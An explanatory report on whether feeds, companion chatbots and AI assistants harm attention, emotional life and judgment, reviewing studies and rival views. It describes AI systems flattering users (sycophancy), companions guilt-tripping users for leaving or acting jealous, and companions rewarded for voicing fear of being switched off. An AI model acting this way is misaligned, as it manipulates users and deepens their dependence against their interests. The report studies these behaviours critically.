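# Attention, emotional dependence and delegated judgment: what recommendation feeds, companion chatbots and AI assistants do to their users as use grows

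## How feeds, companion chatbots and assistants work, and what would count as harm

Most people encounter artificial intelligence day to day through recommendation feeds, companion chatbots and AI assistants. A recommendation feed is the stream of posts or videos that appears when someone opens X, Instagram or TikTok. The software that chooses and orders what a user sees is called a recommender system, and it usually does this by predicting how that user will respond. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, answers questions, gives advice, drafts text and, increasingly, carries out tasks.

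Critics argue that feeds wear down attention, companion chatbots make their users emotionally dependent and assistants weaken judgment. Others answer that the measured effects are small and that people use these products because they benefit from them. A less familiar disagreement is about whether any harm grows in proportion to use, or faster or slower than use. These disputes are hard to judge without knowing what the software does and what would count as harm.

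### How a feed orders posts

X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view of a working feed because the company has published much of its code. The August 2026 release included the weight given to each kind of user action, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Several Slashdot commenters objected that nobody outside the company can check whether the live site runs the published code. This objection is fair and applies to everything below.

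When a user opens the app, the system collects a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from strangers, and a model selects them by comparing the user's past behaviour with the posts on offer. That behaviour, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* lists it, takes in likes, replies, time spent and profile visits, and also blocks and mutes. A second model then estimates how this particular user will react to each candidate. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk through the August code, counts about sixty separate predictions per post: the chance of a like, a reply, a repost, a click on the author's profile, a block, a report, and so on. The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

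score = (weight 1 × prediction 1) + (weight 2 × prediction 2) + …

Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. Here is the sum over three actions for two posts, a friend's holiday photo and a provocative political post by a stranger. The weights are those that JOPR found, and the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Political post: probability | Political post: points |
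|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 4% | 0.200 | 12% | 0.600 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.277 | | 0.503 |

The political post ranks first entirely because of replies. If an engineer changes the reply weight in the configuration file from 5 to 1 and everything else stays the same, including the user and the posts, the photo scores 0.117 and the political post scores 0.023, so the photo ranks first.

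The weights apply to predictions of what one viewer will do, not to counts of what other people have done. Some readers of the code divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, which JOPR shows to be a misreading. Because reports are so rare, their predicted probability is tiny and needs a very large weight to have a noticeable effect on the sum.

After the addition, the software multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, which leaves the political post in the example at 0.377, still ahead. It also lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. The ranking keeps 50 posts, and the user sees 35 of them.

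X has tried something close to the worked example on its real users. In August 2026 its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed, because angry replies led the system to show people more of what had angered them. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had therefore given the reply prediction a "15x boost" on friends' posts. JOPR reads the code as adding 15 to the base weight of 5, which makes it four times as large rather than 15, and only for original posts between people who follow each other. In the example, that would raise the friend's photo to 0.877 and put it first. Bier said that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data, and Engadget's reporter saw no such change in his own feed.

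The weights also change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code, a user called Mick reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, with a like now at 0.708. The formula's inputs have changed as well. Twitter's 2023 version also predicted users' actions, weighted the predictions and added them up, but it apparently left out passive behaviour such as pausing over a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the omission in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, arguing that people pause over trashy material they would never choose to share. The 2026 code does give points for predicted viewing time, though only 0.004 per second. A study of the X feed done in spring may therefore describe a product that no longer exists by autumn.

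### Companions and assistants

A companion chatbot is built on a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model alone has no settled character and no memory of earlier conversations, so the operator adds both. Before each reply, the software typically gives the model a description of the persona (a name, a temperament, a way of talking), some notes from earlier conversations (the user's job, a sick parent, last week's quarrel) and the most recent messages. The model then writes the next line in character.

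Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) distinguishes companions from ordinary chatbots on the grounds that developers build companions for a continuing relationship. Many let users customize the character, from its voice to whether it flirts. Most are free at first and charge later for extras such as voice calls and images, so the developer earns more from people who stay. The article also predicts that better memory will deepen emotional dependence, since a system that recalls what a user has confided feels more like someone who knows them. That is plausible, but the article supports it with a newspaper report rather than any measurement.

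Assistants use the same kind of model, but the final stage of training is different. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) outline the usual method in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude. Developers first train the model on a large body of text. They then collect human judgments of its answers and train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. Developers now add much other training material, including examples they generate from written principles, but human ratings are still central.

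People rate an assistant's replies before they can know how the advice turned out. A person who asks whether to leave a job can judge at once whether the reply is clear and kind, but may take a year to find out whether the advice was good. Sharma and colleagues note that most preference data record short-term preferences, and that training on them can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Feeds also learn from quick reactions, which are easy to record, and both systems can go wrong when a user's quick reaction differs from their considered one.

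Until recently an assistant only produced words, and a person had to act on them. Now assistants are starting to act on their own. In December 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Dots, an "always-on" agent that keeps working on a person's behalf between conversations, to paying users worldwide (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). According to a Korean news report, users cannot delete the agent's memories one at a time (송, 2026, *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*). The same report puts AI payments at under 1% of the total on Black Friday, so people are not yet handing over much of their shopping to AI.

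### How many people use them

According to OpenAI figures reported by Faisal, ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February 2026. Over 100 million people are paying subscribers, or roughly one weekly user in twelve. Growth has been fast even for the industry. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares that time with eight and a half years for Facebook.

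Feeds still have the larger audience. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that Instagram alone had 3 billion monthly users. Monthly counts run higher than weekly ones like ChatGPT's, so the gap between the two is smaller than it looks.

The figures for companion chatbots are the least reliable. In March 2026, Psychiatric Times reported that 16% of adults use them, more than a quarter of a billion people have downloaded a companion app, and tens of millions use one regularly. The 16% comes from a poll of US adults taken eight months earlier, in July 2025. The gap between downloads and regular users suggests that most people who try a companion app do not keep using it.

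People use general assistants as companions too, not only companion apps. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the European think tank CFG, describes the distinction between the two products as blurred in practice, and Sharma and colleagues note that people turn to assistants as friends and partners. An unknown share of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users therefore use it as a companion. Even 2% would be 24 million people, about as many as the low end of "tens of millions".

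### Attention, dependence and judgment

A product harms attention when it takes time or focus that a person would rather have kept. CFG describes the usual mechanisms. Notifications interrupt whatever the user was doing. Endless scrolling and autoplay remove the points where people would naturally stop. Good posts turn up unpredictably among dull ones, and irregular rewards are especially effective at forming habits, which is why people so often compare feeds to slot machines.

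Long hours do not establish harm, though, because harm depends on what the person would have done or felt without the feed. Someone who spends two hours a night on woodworking videos and is glad of it has lost nothing. Someone else may regret the two hours but would otherwise have spent them watching television.

Spending time on something also does not prove that people like it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. Engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, replies and time spent, cannot show whether a user liked a post, because the formula counts an angry reply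 and a delighted one as the same event. The finding does not prove harm either, since many people have good reasons to read what their opponents write.

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that the user finds hard to reduce, and that causes distress or crowds out other sources. Heavy use alone does not meet this definition. A housebound man who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours a day may have more company than before, and may still ring his sister on Sundays. Lonely people also have more reason to seek out a chatbot, so a survey could find that heavy users are lonelier even if the chatbot had made nobody lonely.

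Distress at losing a companion chatbot is better evidence than hours of use, but it is still ambiguous. When Character.AI restricted access for under-18s, young users wrote on forums of "losing the only 'person' who listens", as quoted in Psychiatric Times. This shows attachment, but not whether the chatbot had replaced other people who listened or whether there had never been any.

The third outcome is delegated judgment. Delegation is handing a task, decision or judgment to an AI instead of doing it oneself. It can be a form of what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which is using an outside tool, such as a shopping list, to spare mental work. Delegation can go wrong in two ways. One is deskilling, in which a person loses an ability, or never acquires it, because the tool does the work. The other is situational disempowerment, which Sharma and colleagues define as the extent to which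 a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to think the forest is degraded scrubland. Or she might have the facts right, but the assistant might press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic need above conservation when she would not have done so herself. Or she might see the facts clearly and care about the trees, but run short of time and submit a public comment drafted by the assistant that fails to express her position. In this last case she has lost no ability and could have written the comment herself.

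Deskilling can be harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer steer by the stars because they have satellite navigation. It becomes disempowering only when people need the lost skill to see their situation accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. Deference is not a harm in itself either, since adults sometimes choose to follow someone else's lead. The amount a person delegates is therefore a poor measure of harm. A programmer who hands over a hundred routine tasks a day and checks the results may be better off than someone who asks one question a year, about whether to end a marriage, and follows the answer. Checking matters because people tend to accept a machine's output without examining it enough, which is called automation bias.

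### Scale, integration and what studies can show

"More use" can mean greater scale or deeper integration. Scale is how many people use a system and how often. Integration is how far the system is built into a person's life or an institution's work, through memory, voice, default settings or the power to act. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are a measure of scale. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that 250 million people use ChatGPT's voice features each week, which is some indication of integration. An agent that stays on all day and remembers is another example of integration. One can grow without the other. A hospital that builds an assistant into every patient record has greatly increased integration, though the assistant may have only a few hundred users.

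The scaling ambiguity is the uncertainty about how harm changes with the number of users or with integration. Suppose that one user in a thousand comes to harm. With 10 million users that makes 10,000 people, and with a billion it makes a million. The total grows a hundredfold because there are a hundred times as many users, while the risk to each user stays the same. It is harder to know whether the rate would stay at one in a thousand. It could fall as a product spreads, if the most vulnerable people took it up first and later users are more casual. It could rise if alternatives become scarcer, for instance because the friend a user might have called is also talking to a chatbot. Integration might raise the rate even without new users, if people become more attached to a companion with a long memory than to one that starts over each evening.

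Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of study. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to use a product or go without it, or to use different versions of it, so that a difference between the groups comes from the product and not from the kind of person who chooses it. But trials tend to be short, and a person who gives up a feed for a month still lives among people who have not. In a long-term survey, researchers question the same people repeatedly over years. This can show whether loneliness came before or after heavy use, but it cannot rule out that something else, such as a divorce, caused both. Usage logs record what people did, often on a very large scale, without relying on their memory, but they do not cover the rest of people's lives. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations, but for privacy reasons they looked at each transcript on its own,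 and they could seldom observe what a user valued or did next. They therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself.

Trials and surveys usually report an effect size, most commonly Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If people who gave up a feed average 62 on a wellbeing scale, people who kept it average 60, and individual scores typically lie about 10 points from the average, then d is 0.2. By convention, this is a small effect. It means that the average person in the group that gave up the feed scores higher than about 58% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

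An average can also hide large effects on a minority of users. If a product lowers the wellbeing of one user in twenty by 10 points on that scale and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by half a point and d is 0.05, which most readers would take for no effect. CFG makes this argument forcefully, calling small and contested averages "a mathematical inevitability" when researchers combine every kind of user and use into a single measure of screen time. The arithmetic shows only that a small average is compatible with serious harm to a minority, slight harm to everyone, or harm to some that is offset by benefits to others. Distinguishing between these requires data on individuals over time, most of which the platforms hold.

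There are three competing views about how these products harm people. The first is that companies design them to keep people using them, and the harm to each person builds up with repeated use. The second is that average effects are small, the products mostly serve the people who choose them, and troubled people are drawn to heavy use more often than heavy use creates trouble. The third is that the effect on any one person may be slight, but when a billion people experience it together, society changes in a way that no study of individuals would detect.

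## The view that products designed to hold users cause harm that accumulates

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues at length that companies design these products to keep people using them and that the harm builds up with use. CFG wants to protect "cognitive integrity", which its *Why we turn to AI systems* defines as a person's capacity to pay attention, think critically, make decisions and manage emotions in keeping with their own goals. It argues that thousands of videos or replies can together do much damage, even if no single one does, and that nobody will find the cause by inspecting them one at a time.

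The argument starts from ordinary psychology. New things catch people's attention because noticing change helped their ancestors survive. Unpredictable rewards form habits. People respond socially to anything that talks like a person, even when they know it is a machine, and more strongly to a voice than to text. They also tend to choose whatever takes the least effort, so one fluent answer from a chatbot is more tempting than ten search results to compare. Because everyone shares these tendencies, CFG describes vulnerability as a gradient and rejects the idea that only certain groups are vulnerable. Teenagers and people with depression are more vulnerable than most, but a divorce or a period of isolation can make anyone more so.

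### The loop in a feed

Suppose a fifteen-year-old has fallen out with her friends. Two of the 35 posts in her feed that evening are about loneliness, and she pauses over both. The software records the pauses, and the model raises its estimate of how long she will look at similar posts, so they score higher the next time she opens the app. She sees more of them and pauses over more of them, which gives the model more to learn from. The posts may also leave her lonelier, and so more likely to pause the next day. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) connects this to research on "reinforcing spirals", in which people's interests guide what they watch and what they watch then alters their interests.

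A loop like this can shrink as well as grow. If each session multiplied the number of lonely posts by 1.2, she would see about 12 of them after ten sessions. If the multiplier were 0.9, because she got bored, tapped "not interested" or made up with her friends, she would see fewer than one. Both multipliers are invented, but the view is right only if the real one stays above 1 for a substantial number of people, and for long enough to matter.

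Products designed to hold users apparently do cause accumulating harm to some of them. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites Amnesty International's 2023 study of TikTok, which found that the app rapidly steered users interested in mental health into loops of posts romanticising self-harm. CFG's main case is Molly Russell, who died at 14. In the last six months of her life, platforms showed her more than 2,100 items about depression, self-harm and suicide, or eleven to twelve a day, including some that she had not looked for. The inquest attributed her death to self-harm and found that what she had seen online was damaging her at the time. The case fits the idea of accumulated harm well because no single post would explain her death. It cannot show how many other teenagers saw as much of this material and recovered, or how many would have become as ill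 without it.

If CFG is right about the loop, deleting harmful posts will not stop it. CFG's *Cognitive integrity* illustrates this with Sophie, a fictional 14-year-old who reports some of the self-harm posts in her feed. When one disappears, another takes its place, because the software still predicts that she will look.

### The loop in a chatbot

Li and colleagues apply the same steps to conversation. Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. A feed would record only that this person lingers on posts about betrayal, but the assistant receives the whole story in the person's own words and can ask for more. It replies with sympathy and a plausible explanation, which the person accepts. If the product has a memory, it may store that explanation and start the next week's conversation from it. A reviewer who read any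 single reply might find nothing wrong with it.

Li and colleagues suspect that this loop is tighter than a feed's. A feed has to choose among existing posts, but a chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection. It can also use what people explain about themselves, and memory carries those details from one session to the next. Because the same assistant may help with work, shopping and a failing marriage, an assumption it makes in one conversation can affect its advice in another. Li and colleagues call all this a hypothesis. They also distinguish remembering a user from retraining the model on them, since an assistant can adapt by rereading the current conversation or retrieving stored notes while the underlying model stays the same.

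Some evidence suggests that models give the agreeable replies the loop requires. CFG cites tests in which leading models affirmed users' emotions and endorsed their judgments about 45% more often than people did in similar situations. It also cites Jain and colleagues, who found that models often became more sycophantic when they had more information about the user. Better memory could therefore strengthen the loop, although more frequent agreement is not in itself evidence of harm.

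Ifländer and colleagues also describe how chatbots affect the user's mood. Older systems used one program to detect what a person felt and another to respond. In a chatbot built on a language model, the feeling in a message directly shapes the reply, which then affects the mood in which the person writes the next message. Someone furious with a friend may get a reply that treats the fury as justified, and write back angrier. Sycophancy leads the chatbot to agree, its human manner makes the agreement feel as if it came from a friend, and a design that removes reasons to stop keeps the exchange going. A system can develop these behaviors simply because they raise engagement, without anyone at the company intending harm.

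The outcome Ifländer and colleagues fear most is "affective self-alienation", in which a person's emotional reactions gradually come to reflect the system's influence rather than their own history and values. The new reactions may feel entirely natural to the person. "The harm is in the accumulation", they write, and the human ratings used in training are unlikely to catch it because raters judge one reply at a time.

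Ifländer and colleagues support this with an analysis by Moore and colleagues of more than 391,000 messages from chats in which the users had suffered bad outcomes. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and a chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest after the user had done so. A loop of mutual encouragement would produce this pattern. But the researchers studied people who had already come to harm, and chatbots may flatter contented users just as much. Ifländer and colleagues also cite a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues (2026), in which a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a user who weighs evidence perfectly into a spiral of delusion. This can happen even if the chatbot never invents facts, and even if the user has been warned. The model establishes that such a spiral is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is.

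### From what companies reward to what companions do

The claim that companies cause harm by design needs an account of how a business decision ends up hurting a user. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) attempts this for companion chatbots. It links eight common causes to eighteen traits, and the traits to harms such as lost autonomy and poorer human relationships. The causes include commercial incentives, rushed product cycles and training a system towards the wrong goal. The developers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

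Knox and colleagues describe a trait they call high attachment anxiety. A companion can develop it when a developer tunes it to keep people talking, because needy messages work on some users and the model's training text contains plenty of jealous lovers to imitate. The companion may then complain when the user goes out, and some companion apps already try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. A user who cancels plans to avoid upsetting the companion sees less of their friends and relies on it more. Knox and colleagues suggest a better reply, "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back."

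Some users want a companion chatbot that acts jealous, and Character.AI hosts a character named "possessive boyfriend". Knox and colleagues compare giving such users what they ask for to handing a cigarette to a smoker who wants to quit. The comparison fits users who would like to cut down, but not those who enjoy the drama and have no wish to stop.

Two more of the traits concern how these relationships end. A companion never dies or moves away, so the user has to be the one to leave. One user of the companion app Replika wrote that he was afraid of what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. The opposite problem arises when a company withdraws a product, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface and some users mourned it. This case fits the general view less well, because a company that cared only about holding users would have kept the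 model they were attached to. Knox and colleagues attribute such losses to commercial incentives, which can evidently lead a company to cut users off as well as keep them.

The fourth trait they examine in detail is a tendency to make people protective. In one experiment, participants were more likely to leave a robot switched on if it objected fearfully to being turned off, and many gave compassion as a reason. Optimizing a companion chatbot for engagement could reward it for showing the same kind of fear.

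Knox and colleagues say that the causal links they propose are hypotheses. They collected traits from news reports, expert discussion and science fiction, and kept those they found plausibly harmful. Any of the links could be wrong; needy messages, for instance, might drive most users away. But each link can be tested, for example by randomly assigning users either a clingy companion or a relaxed one.

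Knox and colleagues say a companion harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. A housebound man who talks to a companion for three hours a day might be happier than he was before and still count as harmed, if a less clingy companion would have made him happier still. They say that merely failing to benefit someone is not a harm, but the two are hard to tell apart in a case like this. People who defend companions usually compare them with having no companion, so the two sides can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the product does harm.

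### Small averages and company records

A small average effect can conceal serious harm to a few people, but evidence is needed that such people exist. Haidt and Rausch (2026) offer some in *Social media is harming adolescents*, and say openly that they are arguing one side. They re-examine a review by Hancock and colleagues of 226 studies, which found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and general wellbeing. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) The wellbeing measure combined several different things. When these were separated, social media use had a correlation of 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression.

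These figures are still modest, since a correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. But the lightest and heaviest users can still differ greatly. In a British study of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys spent at least five hours a day.

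The British study does not show whether scrolling or depression came first, since depressed teenagers may scroll more. Separating the outcomes also supports the other side, because if heavier users were more anxious and depressed but the combined score barely changed, they must have done better on some other part of it. Li and colleagues warn about looking for harmed groups after the fact. If a researcher compares twenty groups using the usual statistical threshold, chance alone will make about one seem affected.

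CFG argues that the platforms tell courts the published research is inconclusive while withholding the records that could settle the question. Leaked and court-disclosed documents give this complaint some support. Haidt and Rausch quote a Meta email that gives the company's overall goal as "total teen time spent", and a TikTok executive who said that compulsive use was "baked into" the product. These are strong evidence of what the companies were trying to do. The internal evidence of harm is weaker, because much of it consists of users' own opinions. In one Meta study across six countries, one in three teenage girls said that Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22% said that it improved their body image.

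If the records contained only viewing histories, opening them would help less than CFG suggests. A log records what a girl watched, but not whether she was depressed or why, so researchers would have to combine it with repeated measures of her mental health. Unlike outsiders, the companies can experiment on the real product. They could, for example, turn off autoplay for a million randomly chosen users and follow them for a year. Their silence does not prove that the results would be bad, although a company with reassuring results would have good reason to publish them.

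### What would count against the view

The view risks becoming impossible to disprove, because its supporters can always find a reply to evidence against it. If the average effect is small, they can say that the harm must be concentrated in a minority. If users say they are content, supporters can reply that the product may have changed what contents them, and Ifländer and colleagues define affective harm so that it counts "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". If no data show the harm, supporters can say that the companies must be withholding them. Any of these replies may be right in a given case.

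Li and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the view, propose a stricter approach. They don't count a change of mind as harm in itself, since good advice changes minds too. They want researchers to name the bad outcome in advance, vary one feature at a time, such as memory or style of reply, and keep following people after the sessions end. It would count heavily against the view if vulnerable people did no worse after a year with autoplay, long memory and flattery switched on than with them off. A finding that any harm appeared in the first week and never grew would also count heavily against it.

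The trials so far are short, and their results conflict. Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and, in their updated report, found that the assignment had no significant effect on any measured outcome. This is some evidence against the view, though everyone used a chatbot, so the trial could not compare use with abstention. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that three weeks of sycophantic AI affected where people sought advice and left them less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, which is closer to what the view predicts.

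CFG's best answer is to change what critics have to prove. Depression has many causes, so a company can always blame one of the others. CFG would instead ask whether a specific feature acts on a known route to harm, which is closer to the question a Los Angeles jury faced when it found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. Experiments can settle this much faster. Stothart and colleagues showed in 2015 that a phone notification can impair performance on a demanding task even if the person never touches the phone. But meeting this lower standard proves less, because a student may briefly lose concentration every time her phone buzzes and still be no worse off at the end of the year.

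Haidt and Rausch lower the standard of proof for harm to "more likely than not" because they think a mistaken restriction would do little damage, since children would only have to wait until 16 to open an account. This argument is reasonable for children and social media, but much weaker for an adult who relies on an assistant at work or has only a companion chatbot to talk to, because a mistaken restriction would take away something that person needs.

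## The view that average effects are small and the products mostly serve their users

Some psychologists doubt that these products do much harm. Ferguson (2026) writes in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* that time on social media has "basically zero" power to predict young people's mental health once researchers allow for personality, family and school. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) argues that the case Jonathan Haidt and others have made against social media rests on "shaky, often contradictory research". People who hold this view think that most users keep coming back because they get something they want. In one survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90% said they were lonely, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The survey did not include students who had tried Replika and given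 it up.

The view rests on four arguments, about the direction of cause and effect, the size of the average effects, the words researchers use, and the long history of thinking with tools.

### Troubled people may use these products more

Someone who is depressed may sleep badly, cancel plans and fill the empty hours with a phone, just as lonely people have more reason to seek out a chatbot. To test whether this explains why heavy users report worse mental health in surveys, researchers can measure mental health at the start and see whether heavy users then decline more than light users who began in the same state.

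The blogger Pedro (2026) reports in *Does Time on Social Media Predict Later Mental Health?* that Martina Zetterqvist and colleagues asked more than 3,000 Swedish fifteen-year-olds how much time they spent on social media, then measured their mental health five years later, an unusually long follow-up. Time spent on social media at fifteen did not predict anxiety or depression at twenty once the researchers had allowed for differences already present at the start.

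Most research doesn't adjust for how people were doing at the start. Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, combined 153 studies that followed children over time, and only about a fifth of the effect sizes included this adjustment. Without it, a study can link heavy use at 13 to depression at 14 when the child was already depressed at 12. Cabeza Martinez, Cortesi and Vlachos (2026), who reviewed 55 studies for the European Commission, consider reverse or two-way causation plausible in some settings.

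Even within a single day, it can be unclear whether social media use affects well-being or the reverse. Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2026) studied adolescents' well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends, and concluded that social media contributes to mental health problems in most adolescents. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers embrace complexity in social media and teen mental health* objects that the cause may run the other way. For example, the teenagers spent more time talking to their friends on Snapchat or WhatsApp on days when they felt closer to them, and the apps are unlikely to be the only reason for that closeness.

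But cause and effect can run both ways in the same person. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. The study found that addiction-like social media habits and depressive symptoms can reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls, but it found no such cycle for anxiety. That result is a difficulty for both sides, because one might expect anxious teenagers to retreat to their phones too, and a harmful feed to make people anxious.

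In other cohorts, heavy use did come before worse symptoms. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* draws on yearly surveys of 1,195 adolescents in Melbourne. Using social media for more than two hours a day, rather than less than one, was associated with 6.3 more cases of serious depressive symptoms per 100 adolescents a year later. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* covers 2,350 pupils in London. Those who spent over three hours a day on social networks at 11 or 12 had 47% higher odds of more severe depressive symptoms at 13 to 15 than those who spent half an hour or less. An exploratory study by Folk and Dunn suggests that lonely people who turn to a chatbot may end up lonelier, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

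The Swedish method can also miss harm. If social media had already made a girl depressed by age fifteen, the researchers would have counted her depression as part of her starting point, and their estimate would not have included that harm.

### Small and inconsistent averages

The best-known dispute about averages began in 2019, when the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large surveys covering 355,358 British and American adolescents. The results of such an analysis can depend on which questions count as measures of well-being and which other influences are allowed for, so they ran thousands of defensible combinations and looked at the whole range of results. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and its negative link to well-being was only slightly stronger than that of regularly eating potatoes.

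Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in 2020 that this average combined television with social media and boys with girls, which hid a stronger link between social media and depression in girls. Both sides used largely the same surveys but disagreed about how to analyse them. The link to distress does seem to differ between products. *Platform-specific digital media use and psychological distress among Turkish adults*, based on 1,478 people, links Instagram to slightly more distress and WhatsApp to slightly less, so an average over both would be near zero.

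Researchers who separate social media from other screens still find weak links. *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, November 2026) describes an analysis of 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24. Cotton and Gleeson were surprised to find "only a very weak link" between time on social media and anxiety or depression. Teague and colleagues give fuller numbers. The last column here is the square of each correlation, which is the share of the variation between people that social media use accounts for.

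| Later outcome | Correlation with social media use | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Academic achievement | −0.07 | 0.5% |
| Depression | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| Self-harm thoughts and behaviour | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Substance use | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| Problematic internet use | 0.21 | 4.4% |

The link with depression was also weaker in longer studies. It was 0.12 when researchers followed up within a year, 0.04 after one to three years and 0.03 after more than three. If harm accumulated, one might expect the link to grow stronger. But some weakening would occur anyway, because how much a child scrolls at 12 poorly predicts how much she scrolls at 16. The link with substance use did not weaken. Teague and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because they rest on few studies.

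In *Screen Time and How Weak Meta-Studies Misinform Us*, Ferguson (2026) argues that correlations below 0.10 are usually noise produced by faulty methods, that researchers should never count them as support for a hypothesis, and that an average means little when the studies behind it disagree so much. The last point is sound, because the studies of social media and social or emotional problems varied far more than chance would explain. The cut-off is harder to defend, because a real but modest effect could produce a correlation of 0.09, just as gloomy teenagers could by overstating both their screen time and their sadness. By Ferguson's own count, 6 of the 15 mental health results for social media were above 0.10 anyway.

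A correlation can also be small because the relationship is not a straight line. Ben Singh and colleagues followed 100,991 Australian students in grades 4 to 12 for three years and found a U-shaped relationship between social media use and low well-being, with moderate users doing best, according to HealthDay's *Moderate social media use tied to the best well-being outcomes in teens* (2026). Among girls in grades 7 to 9, the heaviest users had about three times the odds of low well-being compared with moderate users, and among boys a little over twice the odds. A straight line drawn through a U can be almost flat, so the correlation may be tiny even when the heaviest users fare much worse than moderate users. The finding also fits the defenders' claim that ordinary use does most people no harm and may do them good.

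*Social media use and adolescent mental health* (2026), a review of 72 earlier reviews, suggests another reply, that findings conflict because many studies are too small to detect a real effect. Of 15 meta-analyses of general social media use, only 4 drew on studies that typically had at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect in question. This would explain why results are inconsistent, but it doesn't answer the claim that effects are small, since smaller effects require larger studies to detect.

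Studies of "problematic" use, by contrast, consistently find a link with poor mental health. Cabeza Martinez and colleagues warn that this link is partly due to how problematic use is defined. If a questionnaire classifies people as problematic users because they feel miserable when they cannot log on, that group will tend to be more miserable than other users.

### Addiction, attachment and ordinary liking

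People have called new media addictive before. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Few doctors would now call a radio serial addictive. Ferguson's example is violent video games. He writes that most studies once linked them to aggression, but newer studies that fixed their methods in advance did not find the effect. The question is not fully settled, because Teague and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.16 between gaming and aggression, along with signs that studies finding no link had gone unpublished.

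Past false alarms are a reason to ask for good evidence, but they cannot show that the present one is false. Every child who listened to a radio serial heard the same episode, whereas a feed or a companion chatbot adapts to each user.

In 2026 a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo published a critical review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that asks whether people's bonds with robots and chatbots deserve the clinical words. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, sets out the criteria. In classic attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone does four things:

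- wants to stay close to them
- turns to them for comfort when distressed
- uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world
- feels distress when separated from them

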